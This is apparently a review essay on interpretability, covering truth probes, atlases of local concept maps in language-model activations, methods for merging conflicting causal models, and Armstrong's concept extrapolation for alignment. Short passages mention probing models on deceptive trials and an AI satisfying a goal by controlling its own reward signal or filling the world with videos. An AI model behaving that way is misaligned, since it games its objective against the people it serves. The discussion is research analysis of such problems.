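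*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain earlier results of this kind by training a decoder on only the words of statements. After training on statements about cities, the decoder scored 0.50, or chance, on negated statements about Spanish translations. The truth probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama-2 models, so they had used more than wording. But after training on "larger than" statements, the decoder got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the probe was right on only 7% of them for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The smaller model's probe may therefore have relied on wording in this second test.

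*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across a statement and its negation. Consistency also varies by layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' probe for simple facts was nearly perfect on its own task but ranked negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement.

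Even there, transfer failed when the network had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the network did contain the information that the first probe missed.

These studies may conflict partly because they tested different properties. Azizian and colleagues tested whether the model's own answer is correct, while Poulis and colleagues tested whether a given statement is true.

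#### When different directions give the same reading

The geometric evidence for separate truths is weaker than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Two random directions in the Qwen model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 are much more similar than random directions.

Cosine also gives full weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and two probes weight them by (1, 10) and (1, −10). The cosine is −0.98, so the probes look nearly opposite. But the second coordinate varies so little that both probes rank nearly all states by the first. If we weight each coordinate by its variance, the similarity becomes 0.98. Ying and colleagues found that a weighted measure of this kind explained 98% of the variation in how well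 their probes transferred, while ordinary cosine explained 56%.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Marcus Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from real networks. The researchers computed directions for correct answers to general science questions, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. In two small models, every pair of directions had a cosine below 0.15. The science direction still beat the model's own ranking of the answers by 6 to 20 percentage points on related school subjects, though it failed on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes the failure to the right angle between the science and TruthfulQA directions, but the science and biology directions were also nearly at right angles.

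#### One probe or a sum of probes

A probe that works in every domain may be several local maps combined in one vector, so an atlas may still be needed even though Ying and colleagues trained such a probe. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes. If the separate probes barely interfere with one another, their sum can read each task nearly as well as that task's own probe. Ying and colleagues suggest this kind of combination as one reason why pushing activations along their general direction didn't improve the model's answers.

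If a probe trained on a single domain also works on others, that is better evidence of a shared direction, because the probe was not trained on those other domains. But for someone who only wants readings, a sum works well for joining maps, provided that the training data cover every region. When Azizian and colleagues left a task out of the training mixture, performance on it dropped substantially.

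### The same statement in two settings

A test on an overlap needs two maps of the same states. Poulis and colleagues came close to this by fitting probes to the same statements under two prompts, the bare statement and the statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes were almost at right angles, while probes fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Probes from the bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when applied to the other prompt. But adding a question changes the activations, so the two probes were still fitted to different states.

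In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared individual statements with and without supporting text. They told each model to argue for or against each statement, then subtracted the activations for the false side from those for the true side. The resulting "truth vectors" with and without the text were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers of all four models but never reached zero.

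The angle is weak evidence about truth, because it doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Relabelling a true statement as false reverses both of its vectors, so the angle between them stays the same. The measurement therefore shows how context changes the difference between arguing for a statement and arguing against it. Noise would also keep the angle above zero.

The region where a local map applies may change while the model is in use. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. General information unrelated to the conversation mostly kept its status. The region where a truth map applies may therefore depend on both the topic and the conversation so far.

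Some apparent changes in a model's representations come from refitting the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 versions of a system prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. With a new truth probe for each version, scores on the deceptive trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made some prompts appear to reverse the representation. A single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. The angle between two separately fitted probes therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from refitting.

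### An atlas of Llama's activations

Javidnia made the most direct attempt to build an atlas from a language model's internal states. Javidnia grouped about 200,000 activations into 128 clusters, each of which serves as a chart. The activations come from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code. Each activation has 3,072 coordinates, but a chart keeps only 32, one for each of the directions along which its cluster varies most. Two neighbouring charts overlap at the points whose two nearest cluster centres belong to those charts.

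For each overlap, Javidnia estimates the translation between the charts in two ways. The first fits a linear translation to the points near the border and keeps only its rotation or reflection, Q. The second uses only the two sets of axes and finds the rotation or reflection P that best lines them up. *Shearing* is the size of the difference between Q and P, divided by its largest possible value, 2√*k* for charts with *k* coordinates. The overlap's mismatch is the rotation or reflection that remains after applying Q and then undoing P. Javidnia chooses loops of charts with the spanning-tree procedure and multiplies the mismatches around each loop. The *holonomy* score measures how far the product is from leaving everything unchanged.

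The mean shearing was 0.20, the value we would get if Q and P differed by a turn of 23 degrees in every direction. The mean holonomy was 0.554, equivalent to a turn of 46 degrees.

| Network and layer | Mean holonomy | Median shearing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 4 | 0.668 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 0.430 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 0.554 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 0.690 | 0.24 |
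| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.546 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16, random axes | 1.002 | 0.64 |

The results are repeatable. Five random seeds gave mean holonomies between 0.545 and 0.558, and changing the number of clusters from 128 to 64 or 256 barely changed the mean. Shearing fell as the clusters became smaller, as one would expect if small regions are easier to match. The strictest filter on unreliable links left 17 of the 84 loops and lowered the mean holonomy to 0.456, but the worst remaining loop still had a holonomy of 0.789.

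The last row of the table is a control in which random axes replaced each chart's own. With random axes, the loops did no better than chance, which is a holonomy of about 1. The real charts therefore have something in common with their neighbours. A stricter control would split one cluster at random into two charts. Any shearing between the halves would be an artefact of the method, and comparing it with 0.20 would show how much of the measured mismatch is real.

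Javidnia also measured *jamming*, or crowding among features within a single chart. The jamming score correlated with the measured interference between features in Llama (0.63), but not in Qwen or Gemma.

#### Two problems with the scales

The paper gives the range of the holonomy score as 0 to 1, but the score is a difference of up to 2√*k* divided by √(2*k*), so it can reach √2, or about 1.41. The highest value in the control was 1.045, which confirms that the score can exceed 1. The error doesn't affect comparisons between networks, but it makes 0.554 look closer to the maximum than it is.

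The other problem is that one link, whose border points Javidnia resampled many times, has a shearing of about 0.70, while the largest value for any link in the main results is 0.374. Leaving the 2 out of the denominator could explain this, since it would turn 0.35 into 0.70. But a second resampled link has values from 0.04 to 0.07, which fit the usual scale, so the error would have to be in only one table. The averages over all links look sound.

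#### What the mismatches measure

Shearing measures the difference between two estimates of one correspondence, not a disagreement between two descriptions of the same state. The formulas imply that if the border points lay entirely within the first chart's 32 directions, the fitted translation would only line up the axes, apart from a tiny correction term, and the shearing would be practically zero. The score therefore reflects what the first chart leaves out of the activations, which may or may not matter for any human concept.

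The holonomy has a more serious flaw. Each link's mismatch is a rotation or reflection written in the coordinates of the chart where that link starts. The published formula multiplies these mismatches without first translating them into the coordinates of a single chart. The method that chooses a chart's axes leaves their signs arbitrary, so reversing one axis can change the product around a loop even though nothing about the network has changed.

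The mean holonomy of 0.554 is also unsurprising, and it is not evidence of a twist beyond the mismatches on the individual links. If each link had the average mismatch of 23 degrees, in a direction unrelated to the others, a loop of four links would score about 0.54 and a loop of five about 0.59. Many loops in a network of 90 charts are probably at least that long.

The score could also miss a real twist. In the clock example, translating "up" around three correct maps turned it into "down". If both estimates of each translation had been correct, the mismatch would still have been zero for every link and for the loop. Javidnia warns that the results depend on the second estimate, P, and don't prove that the underlying space has a twisted shape. The results show that neighbouring clusters in these networks have related but different main directions, which is a reason to expect local maps to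 differ, but they don't show whether maps of a human concept would join.

### What stays the same under rewording

In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Bryce Grant and Peng Wang built a sheaf over networks of paraphrases. They looked for directions in activation space that stay the same when the wording changes, which they call H⁰, and for those that change most, which they call H¹. The method needs no labels for concepts. In five models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters, 20 of the stable directions were enough to retrieve facts with 60% to 68% accuracy. According to the project's web page, this was nearly twice as good as LEACE, a standard method for finding and erasing a concept.

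The changeable directions had 3.5 to 26.5 times as much effect on the models' output as control directions with the same variance. Directions that carry phrasing should have large effects, because a model's next word depends heavily on how the text so far is phrased. The models may still use the stable content as well.

Llama-2-7B was much more fragile than the other models. After random disturbances, it could produce only 4.2% of the facts, compared with 12% to 14% after disturbances along chosen directions. The latter figure rose to 31% when the researchers adapted the sheaf's maps to the model's architecture.

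In sheaf theory, H⁰ consists of the global sections. The stable directions resemble these because each gives one reading that holds for every phrasing. H¹ normally records obstructions to gluing, but a direction that varies with wording is not necessarily an obstruction, since the model can store the same fact in different places for two phrasings and still allow a perfect translation between them. Paraphrases are also an easy case for an atlas because their content is the same by design, whereas a truth map has to hold across changes of topic, task and speaker.

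According to the project page, deeper layers of the larger models had more persistent holes in their clouds of activations than random data did. Regions around a hole can form a ring with no state common to all of them. Translating a description from region to region around such a ring can produce a different description from the original, even if each translation is correct.

### Whether activations form a manifold

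A geometric atlas requires a *manifold*, a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point, usually with the same number of dimensions throughout. A flag on a thin pole is not a manifold, because the flag is two-dimensional, the pole is one-dimensional, and neither a two-coordinate nor a one-coordinate chart works where they meet. A *stratified space* can join pieces of different dimensions like these.

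In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) argue that language models' embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text) form a stratified space. They took 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles, and trained a model to sort the embeddings into five strata. They counted the directions needed to capture 75% of the variation in each stratum. The counts ranged from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 5 to 15 in the older RoBERTa.

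The experiment fits strata but doesn't test whether they exist, because Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five in advance and their method could not have returned a single manifold. An ordinary manifold can also produce unequal counts of directions. On a sphere, for example, a small patch is nearly flat and needs two directions, while a large piece curves enough to need three. Li and Sarwate also cite an earlier study by Robinson and colleagues that found strata in token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for individual words and word fragments.

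If the strata are real, Javidnia's choice of 32 coordinates for every chart is wrong for many charts, and the theory of submersions and foliations doesn't apply where strata meet. Concept maps would still be possible, because a function that gives a value of "true" or "warm" to each state can be defined on any set, and the conditions for translating between two such functions don't involve dimension.

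#### Networks that learn their own charts

Researchers can also train a network to produce an atlas. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues, 2026) gives each chart its own encoder and decoder, and uses no labels to assign images to charts. An image goes mostly to the chart whose encoder places it nearest the centre of that chart's coordinates. After training on handwritten digits and on clothing, a chart typically covered one class or two related ones. On photographs of faces, the charts divided by facial features, lighting and background.

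Coomans and colleagues point out that sorting images into charts creates a partition, which has no overlaps. The cells that Pîslar and colleagues used for GPT-2 don't overlap either. Coomans and colleagues therefore add overlaps after training. They find where an image fits two charts equally well and construct a transition map there, which lets them move smoothly from one chart to the next. An earlier autoencoder with several charts also had transition maps, but its designers never constructed the overlaps where those maps should hold.

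Many of the categories are ones that people use, even though nobody chose them. This is encouraging for attempts to find regions for concept maps automatically. But the tests covered only images, and these charts have decoders, which concept maps lack.

### A direct test with human concepts

Two truth probes that are both accurate on their overlap will agree there because both match the human labels, so this agreement doesn't show that the concept maps fit together. An experiment has to compare the probes on states that neither was trained on.

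One design would use a grid of topics and formats and fit four truth maps to one network. Two maps would each be meant to cover one format, plain statements or dialogues, on any topic. The other two would each be meant to cover one topic, biology or geography, in any format. Plain statements about biology would then belong to both the plain-statement map and the biology map. There are four such overlaps, which connect the maps in a ring, and no state belongs to all four maps. The researchers would leave the overlaps out of the training data and fit the maps to other combinations, such as plain statements about history and exam questions about biology.

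The researchers would then freeze the maps and compare their readings on the held-out states. They should also fit each map several times to different samples, because a difference between two maps is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two fits of the same map. Some held-out prompts should ask for false answers, to separate truth from the answer the prompt asks for. Finally, the researchers would translate readings from map to map around the ring, and edit activations in the overlaps to see which map better predicts the network's answers.

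The most important comparison is with a single probe trained on the combined data from all four maps. If that probe reads the held-out states as well as the local maps do, an atlas isn't needed to read truth from that network. If the local maps do better and their readings translate from one map to another, they would form the first tested atlas of a human concept. The maps might also be accurate on most of the overlap but contradict each other on the rest, and the researchers would then have to decide which map to believe.

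## Resolving a disagreement between two maps

Choosing which map to believe makes sense only if one of them is wrong, perhaps because somebody fitted it badly. But "warmth" may be one word for two quantities, in which case both warmth maps can be right. Armstrong discusses almost exactly this case in the AXRP interview. The old concept behind "it feels hot today" has two direct successors, the physicist's temperature and the sensation of heat. The cold-weather map gives *a*, the temperature, and the hot-weather map's *a* + *b* is closer to the sensation. Other concepts have only one obvious successor. For example, a car painted a new colour is still a car.

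Someone who wants to keep using the word "warmth" can resolve the disagreement in several ways. We can compare them using two mild days, a dry one with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and a cooler, humid one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The last column gives the predicted effect of a humidifier that raises *b* from 0 to 1 while *a* stays at 1.

| Repair | Dry day (2, 0) | Humid day (1, 2) | Effect of the humidifier |
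|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the overlap to *b* = 0 | 2 | no agreed reading | no prediction |
| Keep only what both maps can express | "mild" | "mild" | none |
| Keep both variables | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | humidity rises by 1 |
| Average the readings | 2 | 2 | warmth rises by ½ |
| Trust the cold-weather map | 2 | 1 | none |
| Trust the hot-weather map | 2 | 3 | warmth rises by 1 |

### What each repair costs

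Shrinking the overlap restores agreement, since the two readings are equal whenever the air is dry. If we remove the four humid mild states from only one map, the other covers them alone, which amounts to accepting its readings there. If we remove them from both, no map covers them and the collection is no longer an atlas. The AI's path also runs through this gap. An hour after the state (3, 1), the air has cooled to (2, 1), where the person has no reading. If humid mild days are rare, the gap may be acceptable, because the remaining readings are as good as before.

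Keeping only what both maps can express gives all six mild states the same value, because they are linked through states that one map or the other reads as equal. The twelve states then have three values between them, one for the three states where *a* is 0, one for (3, 2) alone, and one for the other eight. The hot states (3, 0) and (3, 1) get the same value as the mild ones because the hot-weather map gives them readings that it also gives to mild days. The disagreement can no longer mislead anybody, but the concept doesn't distinguish a cool, dry day from most hot ones.

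Keeping both variables loses nothing, because on a mild day the pair of readings identifies the AI's state. In Armstrong's terms this is a refinement, because it splits a cold-weather reading of 1 into three different situations. However, the person now has to learn a new concept, and since the AI in this example tracks only these two variables, the map no longer simplifies anything. Repairing every disagreement this way in a real network would push the number of variables back towards the thousands that the maps were meant to summarise.

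Averaging gives *a* + *b*/2, which matches neither map on any humid day. Its predicted rise of ½ from the humidifier is wrong if either map is right about the humidifier. Averaging does limit the worst possible error. On the humid day in the table, the average is off by 1 whichever map is right, while the wrong map is off by 2. Averaging also works well for two noisy measurements of one quantity. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.35. But humidity pushes the two readings apart in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't cancel its effect.

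Trusting one map gives a definite prediction, but it requires a reason to trust that map on humid mild days. It also leaves a jump in warmth at the edge of the overlap. As the air cools from (3, 2) to (0, 2) over three hours, warmth falls from 5 on the hot-weather map to 0 on the cold-weather map. Trusting the hot-weather map in between gives 5, 4, 3, 0, and trusting the cold-weather map gives 5, 2, 1, 0. Changing only the readings for the mild states can't restore the rule that warmth falls by one each hour, because warmth would still have to fall by 5 in three hours.

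### Mixing the models, or choosing how far to trust each

D'Acunto and colleagues designed an adjustment process for networks of causal models that averages probabilities rather than readings. If one model gives the humid day a reading of 1 with certainty and another gives it 3 with certainty, then with equal weights both would end up assigning a probability of ½ to 1, ½ to 3, and zero to the average, 2. This is more informative than a single averaged reading because it preserves the disagreement as uncertainty. It is still the wrong kind of answer if "warmth" covers two quantities, because then both readings are correct and neither is uncertain.

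Armstrong's formalism represents the choice between trusting one model and mixing two as a weight, α. Two generalised models with compatible probabilities have an underlying model that combines them, and *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) extends this to models that contradict each other. The relation between them, *r*, then has to meet only the weak condition that it links every environment with a positive probability in either model to at least one environment with a positive probability in the other. Let *L*(*r*) be the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make them compatible. For any α from 0 to 1, there is a combined model whose probabilities differ from the first model's by α*L*(*r*) and from the second's by (1 − α)*L*(*r*). Setting α to 0 treats the first model as correct and the second as an approximation, setting it to 1 does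 the reverse, and any value in between treats both as approximations.

Suppose we want to predict whether the AI will switch on a fan on a humid, mild day. A model built on the cold-weather map gives a probability of 0.2, and one built on the hot-weather map gives 0.6. They differ by 0.4 on "yes" and by 0.4 on "no", so *L*(*r*), the sum of the two differences, is 0.8. The combined model gives 0.2 if α is 0, 0.4 if α is ½ and 0.6 if α is 1. The total error is 0.8 in every case, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one weight over another.

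Armstrong suggests measuring the severity of an ontological crisis with *L*(*r*), which is small if the old and new models make similar predictions or differ only in unlikely situations. But *L*(*r*) doesn't measure how much the concepts have changed. If we link the warmth readings that occur together in some mild state, the two maps' probabilities are already compatible and *L*(*r*) is zero, even though the readings differ in four of the six states. On this account there is nothing to correct, and averaging would make two accurate descriptions less accurate.

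But that result depends on the choice of links. If we assume both maps measure the same quantity, only equal readings should be linked. The hot-weather readings of 3 and 4 then have no partner, and the theorem doesn't apply. Choosing the links therefore requires already having decided whether the word covers one quantity or two. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* raises the related objection that it is no longer clear what the relation means once the two models fundamentally disagree about part of the world.

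### Deciding whose model governs which variable

How people built a map can be a reason to trust it over another. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) studies this in a different setting, where a policymaker consults several experts, each with a causal model, but no longer has access to the data behind the models. Bradley, Dietrich and List had already shown that no rule for merging causal models can meet a short list of plausible requirements, such as accepting any set of models and never letting one expert decide everything. In response, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern merge only compatible models and reject one of the requirements as unreasonable.

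Under the basic definition, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one of them *dominates*. The models must agree on how that variable depends on the other shared variables, but the dominant one may describe the intermediate steps in more detail. The merged model takes its equation for the variable from the dominant one. In one example, two experts on famine agree that low rainfall leads to poor harvests. One thinks political conflict causes famine only through poor harvests, and the other thinks it causes famine directly. Neither model dominates, so a policymaker can't merge them as they stand.

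Two maps that conflict over one concept can still be merged where they agree. Alrajeh and colleagues also describe models of radicalisation in two American prison systems that conflict, under the basic definition, only over what determines order in the prisons. They split models into parts so that a policymaker can merge the parts that are compatible. An atlas could likewise keep an agreed account of other concepts while the account of warmth is in dispute.

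#### Experts who looked at different things

Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, deal with experts who disagree because they studied different things. For each variable they record a *focus set*, which contains every factor that the expert considered as a possible cause. This separates a factor that the expert tested and found to have no effect from one that the expert never thought about. Model 1 *can explain* model 2 with respect to a variable C if three conditions hold:

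- Both models allow the same values of C.
- Expert 1's focus set for C contains everything in expert 2's.
- Whatever values someone gives by hand to the factors in expert 2's focus set, and whatever the background conditions in model 2, there are background conditions in model 1 that give the same value of C.

Two models are compatible if, for every variable they share, one model can explain the other. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from whichever model explains the other for that variable.

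Their example is a chemical reaction that needs two reactants, A and B. The amount of A is equal to an input A′, and the amount of B depends on an input B′. Both inputs range from 1 to 3, the amounts of A and B can range from 1 to 5, and the temperature is freezing, cool or hot. Expert 1 specialises in the reaction and expert 2 in how B forms.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
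| Factors considered for B | B′ | B′, temperature | B′, temperature |
| Amount of B | B′ | B′ + 2 if freezing, otherwise B′ | as expert 2 |
| Factors considered for the reaction | A, B, temperature | A, B | A, B, temperature |
| The reaction occurs if A + B is at least | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot | 5 | as expert 1 |

Expert 1 can explain expert 2's results about the reaction by supposing expert 2 worked in cool conditions, where the threshold is 5. Expert 2 can explain expert 1's results about B by supposing it wasn't freezing. The models are therefore compatible, with expert 1's taking precedence for the reaction and expert 2's for B.

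The merged model can contradict either expert. If it is freezing and both inputs are 2, expert 2 predicts a reaction because A + B = 2 + 4 = 6, but the merged model predicts none because 6 is below expert 1's threshold of 9. If it is freezing, B′ is 3 and somebody sets A to 4 by hand, expert 1 predicts a total of 7 and no reaction. In the merged model, B is 5, so the total reaches 9 and the reaction occurs.

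Explaining each variable separately is not always enough. Suppose one expert holds that C is true exactly when A and B differ. A second expert holds that A and B both copy D, and allows C to be true or false. Each variable passes the test, but in the merged model A and B never differ, so C can never be true. Friedenberg and Halpern consider such models incompatible and call for more experiments.

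#### The same test for warmth

We can treat the two warmth maps as two experts' equations for warmth on mild days, on a common scale from 0 to 5. If the people who built the cold-weather map never considered humidity, their focus set contains only *a*. The hot-weather map can then account for all their results if we assume the air was dry, since *a* + 0 = *a*. This is a reason to trust the hot-weather map on humid mild days.

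If they did test humidity and found no effect, both focus sets contain *a* and *b*. When *a* and *b* are both 1, one equation gives 1 and the other 2, and no background conditions can reconcile them. The models are therefore incompatible, even though the equations are the same as before.

The dry-air explanation is convincing partly because one assumption covers every result. Friedenberg and Halpern count how many different background conditions an explanation needs and suggest giving less weight to a merger that needs many. If the hot-weather map matched the cold-weather map's readings only with a different humidity for each one, the match would look contrived.

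When two models are incompatible, a policymaker can also keep both and assign each a probability, a method that Friedenberg and Halpern take from the earlier work. Suppose the policymaker's confidence is 0.8 in the cold-weather map and 0.6 in the hot-weather map, and that their errors are independent. The weight for "only the cold-weather map is right" is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the weight for "only the hot-weather map is right" is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 73% and 27%.

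All of this assumes that the two experts mean the same thing by "warmth". Alrajeh and colleagues state that their approach doesn't cover experts who use one name for different phenomena. This is a serious limitation for concept maps, because the method would use one map's account of "warmth" even if the word should be split into two concepts.

### When a preference depends on the disputed word

Suppose somebody tells the AI to make the house as warm as possible, and the AI can produce only the dry day or the humid day from the first table. The cold-weather map ranks the dry day higher, 2 to 1, while the hot-weather map ranks the humid day higher, 3 to 2. Averaging the two maps gives a tie, which neither map supports. Keeping both variables describes the two days perfectly but doesn't rank them.

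Trusting one map produces a ranking, but the reasons given so far for trusting it concern accuracy. An experiment might show that the AI's fan depends on *a* + *b*, which would establish what a variable inside the AI tracks but not what the person wanted. Someone protecting water pipes from frost cares about temperature, someone sitting in the room probably cares about how warm it feels, and someone worried about mould may prefer the dry day whichever map is used.

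Armstrong calls this kind of failure *model splintering*, in which the features or concepts underlying a goal break down when the model changes. Armstrong's slides extend the idea to morality, where systems based on honour, law, religion or utility share many conclusions but rest on concepts that can't be compared directly. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the proposed remedy as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one, and argue that AI alignment requires it.

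The first step is to generate several candidate rewards instead of picking one. In Armstrong's toy example, an AI's reward depends on images of smiling people marked "happy" and unsmiling people marked "sad". Once the AI learns to change the text, the expression and the text no longer match, and the AI should produce one candidate reward based on faces and another based on text. For the house, the candidates would be "raise *a*" and "raise *a* + *b*".

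The candidates that appear depend on the data the AI has seen. Armstrong's team worked with pictures of two identical digits, one above the other. A person sees the top digit and the bottom digit as the two features, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to sort the pictures. Unlabelled pictures with a 0 above a 1 make the top and bottom digits the useful candidates, while pictures that mix halves of digits would lead to others. Similarly, an AI with no humid mild days in its data would have little basis for separating *a* from *a* + *b*.

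Somebody then has to choose among the candidates. Armstrong mentions asking people, idealising their answers, and excluding any candidate that the AI could satisfy by controlling its own reward signal. One could also extend people's everyday preferences first and then fit them to people's preferences about preferences, or do this in the opposite order. Armstrong doesn't know which method will work best. The choice can be easier than it is for warmth. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, but nearly everyone would choose real happy people over videos of them. Armstrong strongly believes that an AI with a good world model could find the candidate about real people fairly easily, but hasn't proved it.

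#### Objections to Armstrong's account

Armstrong accepts that the account doesn't guarantee success. There is no true essence of human values for an extension to approach, so theory doesn't determine whether the method will work. The formalism is general enough to include toy worlds where extension is easy and others where there are too many candidates and mistakes do too much harm. Armstrong therefore treats whether the method works as mainly an experimental question. The category theorist hopes that the formalism will yield theorems about when a procedure for updating models is safe and when it must fail, once somebody settles its definition of a morphism.

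Another critic objected that Armstrong conflates two problems. An AI whose model has always included humidity may encounter its first humid mild day, or an AI may add humidity to a model that lacked it. Armstrong replied that the same responses may work for both. That is plausible once the problem has arisen, but preventing the first requires monitoring the environment, while preventing the second requires monitoring the learning process.

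Deciding whose endorsement counts is harder. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what its writers intended. People who call this a success already hold the extended value, which many people at the time would have rejected. The ranking a person would endorse can therefore depend on whether they are asked before or after the concept changes.

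### Evidence for choosing a repair

The easiest evidence to get is often a record of how people built each map. If nobody tested the cold-weather map in humid air, and dry air alone explains its results, the hot-weather map is more likely to be right about mild, humid days. If both teams tested humidity and reached opposite conclusions, only new experiments can show whether one team made a mistake or the two were measuring different things.

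Averaging makes sense if the disagreement is mostly noise, and refitting each map on fresh samples would help to show whether it is. The warmth maps differ by exactly *b* in every mild state. Noise would not follow another variable so closely, so this pattern is a reason to look for a missing distinction.

The most informative experiment is to raise *b* while holding *a* fixed and watch several outputs that should depend on warmth, such as whether the AI runs the fan and how fast it expects ice to melt. If they all respond as they would to a one-step rise in *a*, the evidence favours the hot-weather map. If none responds, it favours the cold-weather map. If the fan decision responds but the melting forecast doesn't, the AI is using two quantities and the person needs both. If every output responds half as strongly as it would to that rise in *a*, the evidence supports the formula *a* + *b*/2.

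If the disagreement is about a preference, the person has to see the distinction before choosing. A researcher could show pairs of days such as (2, 0) and (1, 2), with both variables labelled, and ask the person to choose between them for different purposes. If the choices follow *a* + *b* for every purpose, one map is enough for that person. If they change with the purpose, the instruction has to name the quantity it refers to. If the person is indifferent among all mild days, the coarse value "mild" is enough. If the person can't decide and a mistake would be costly, it is safer to leave the humid mild days without a reading and have the AI ask.
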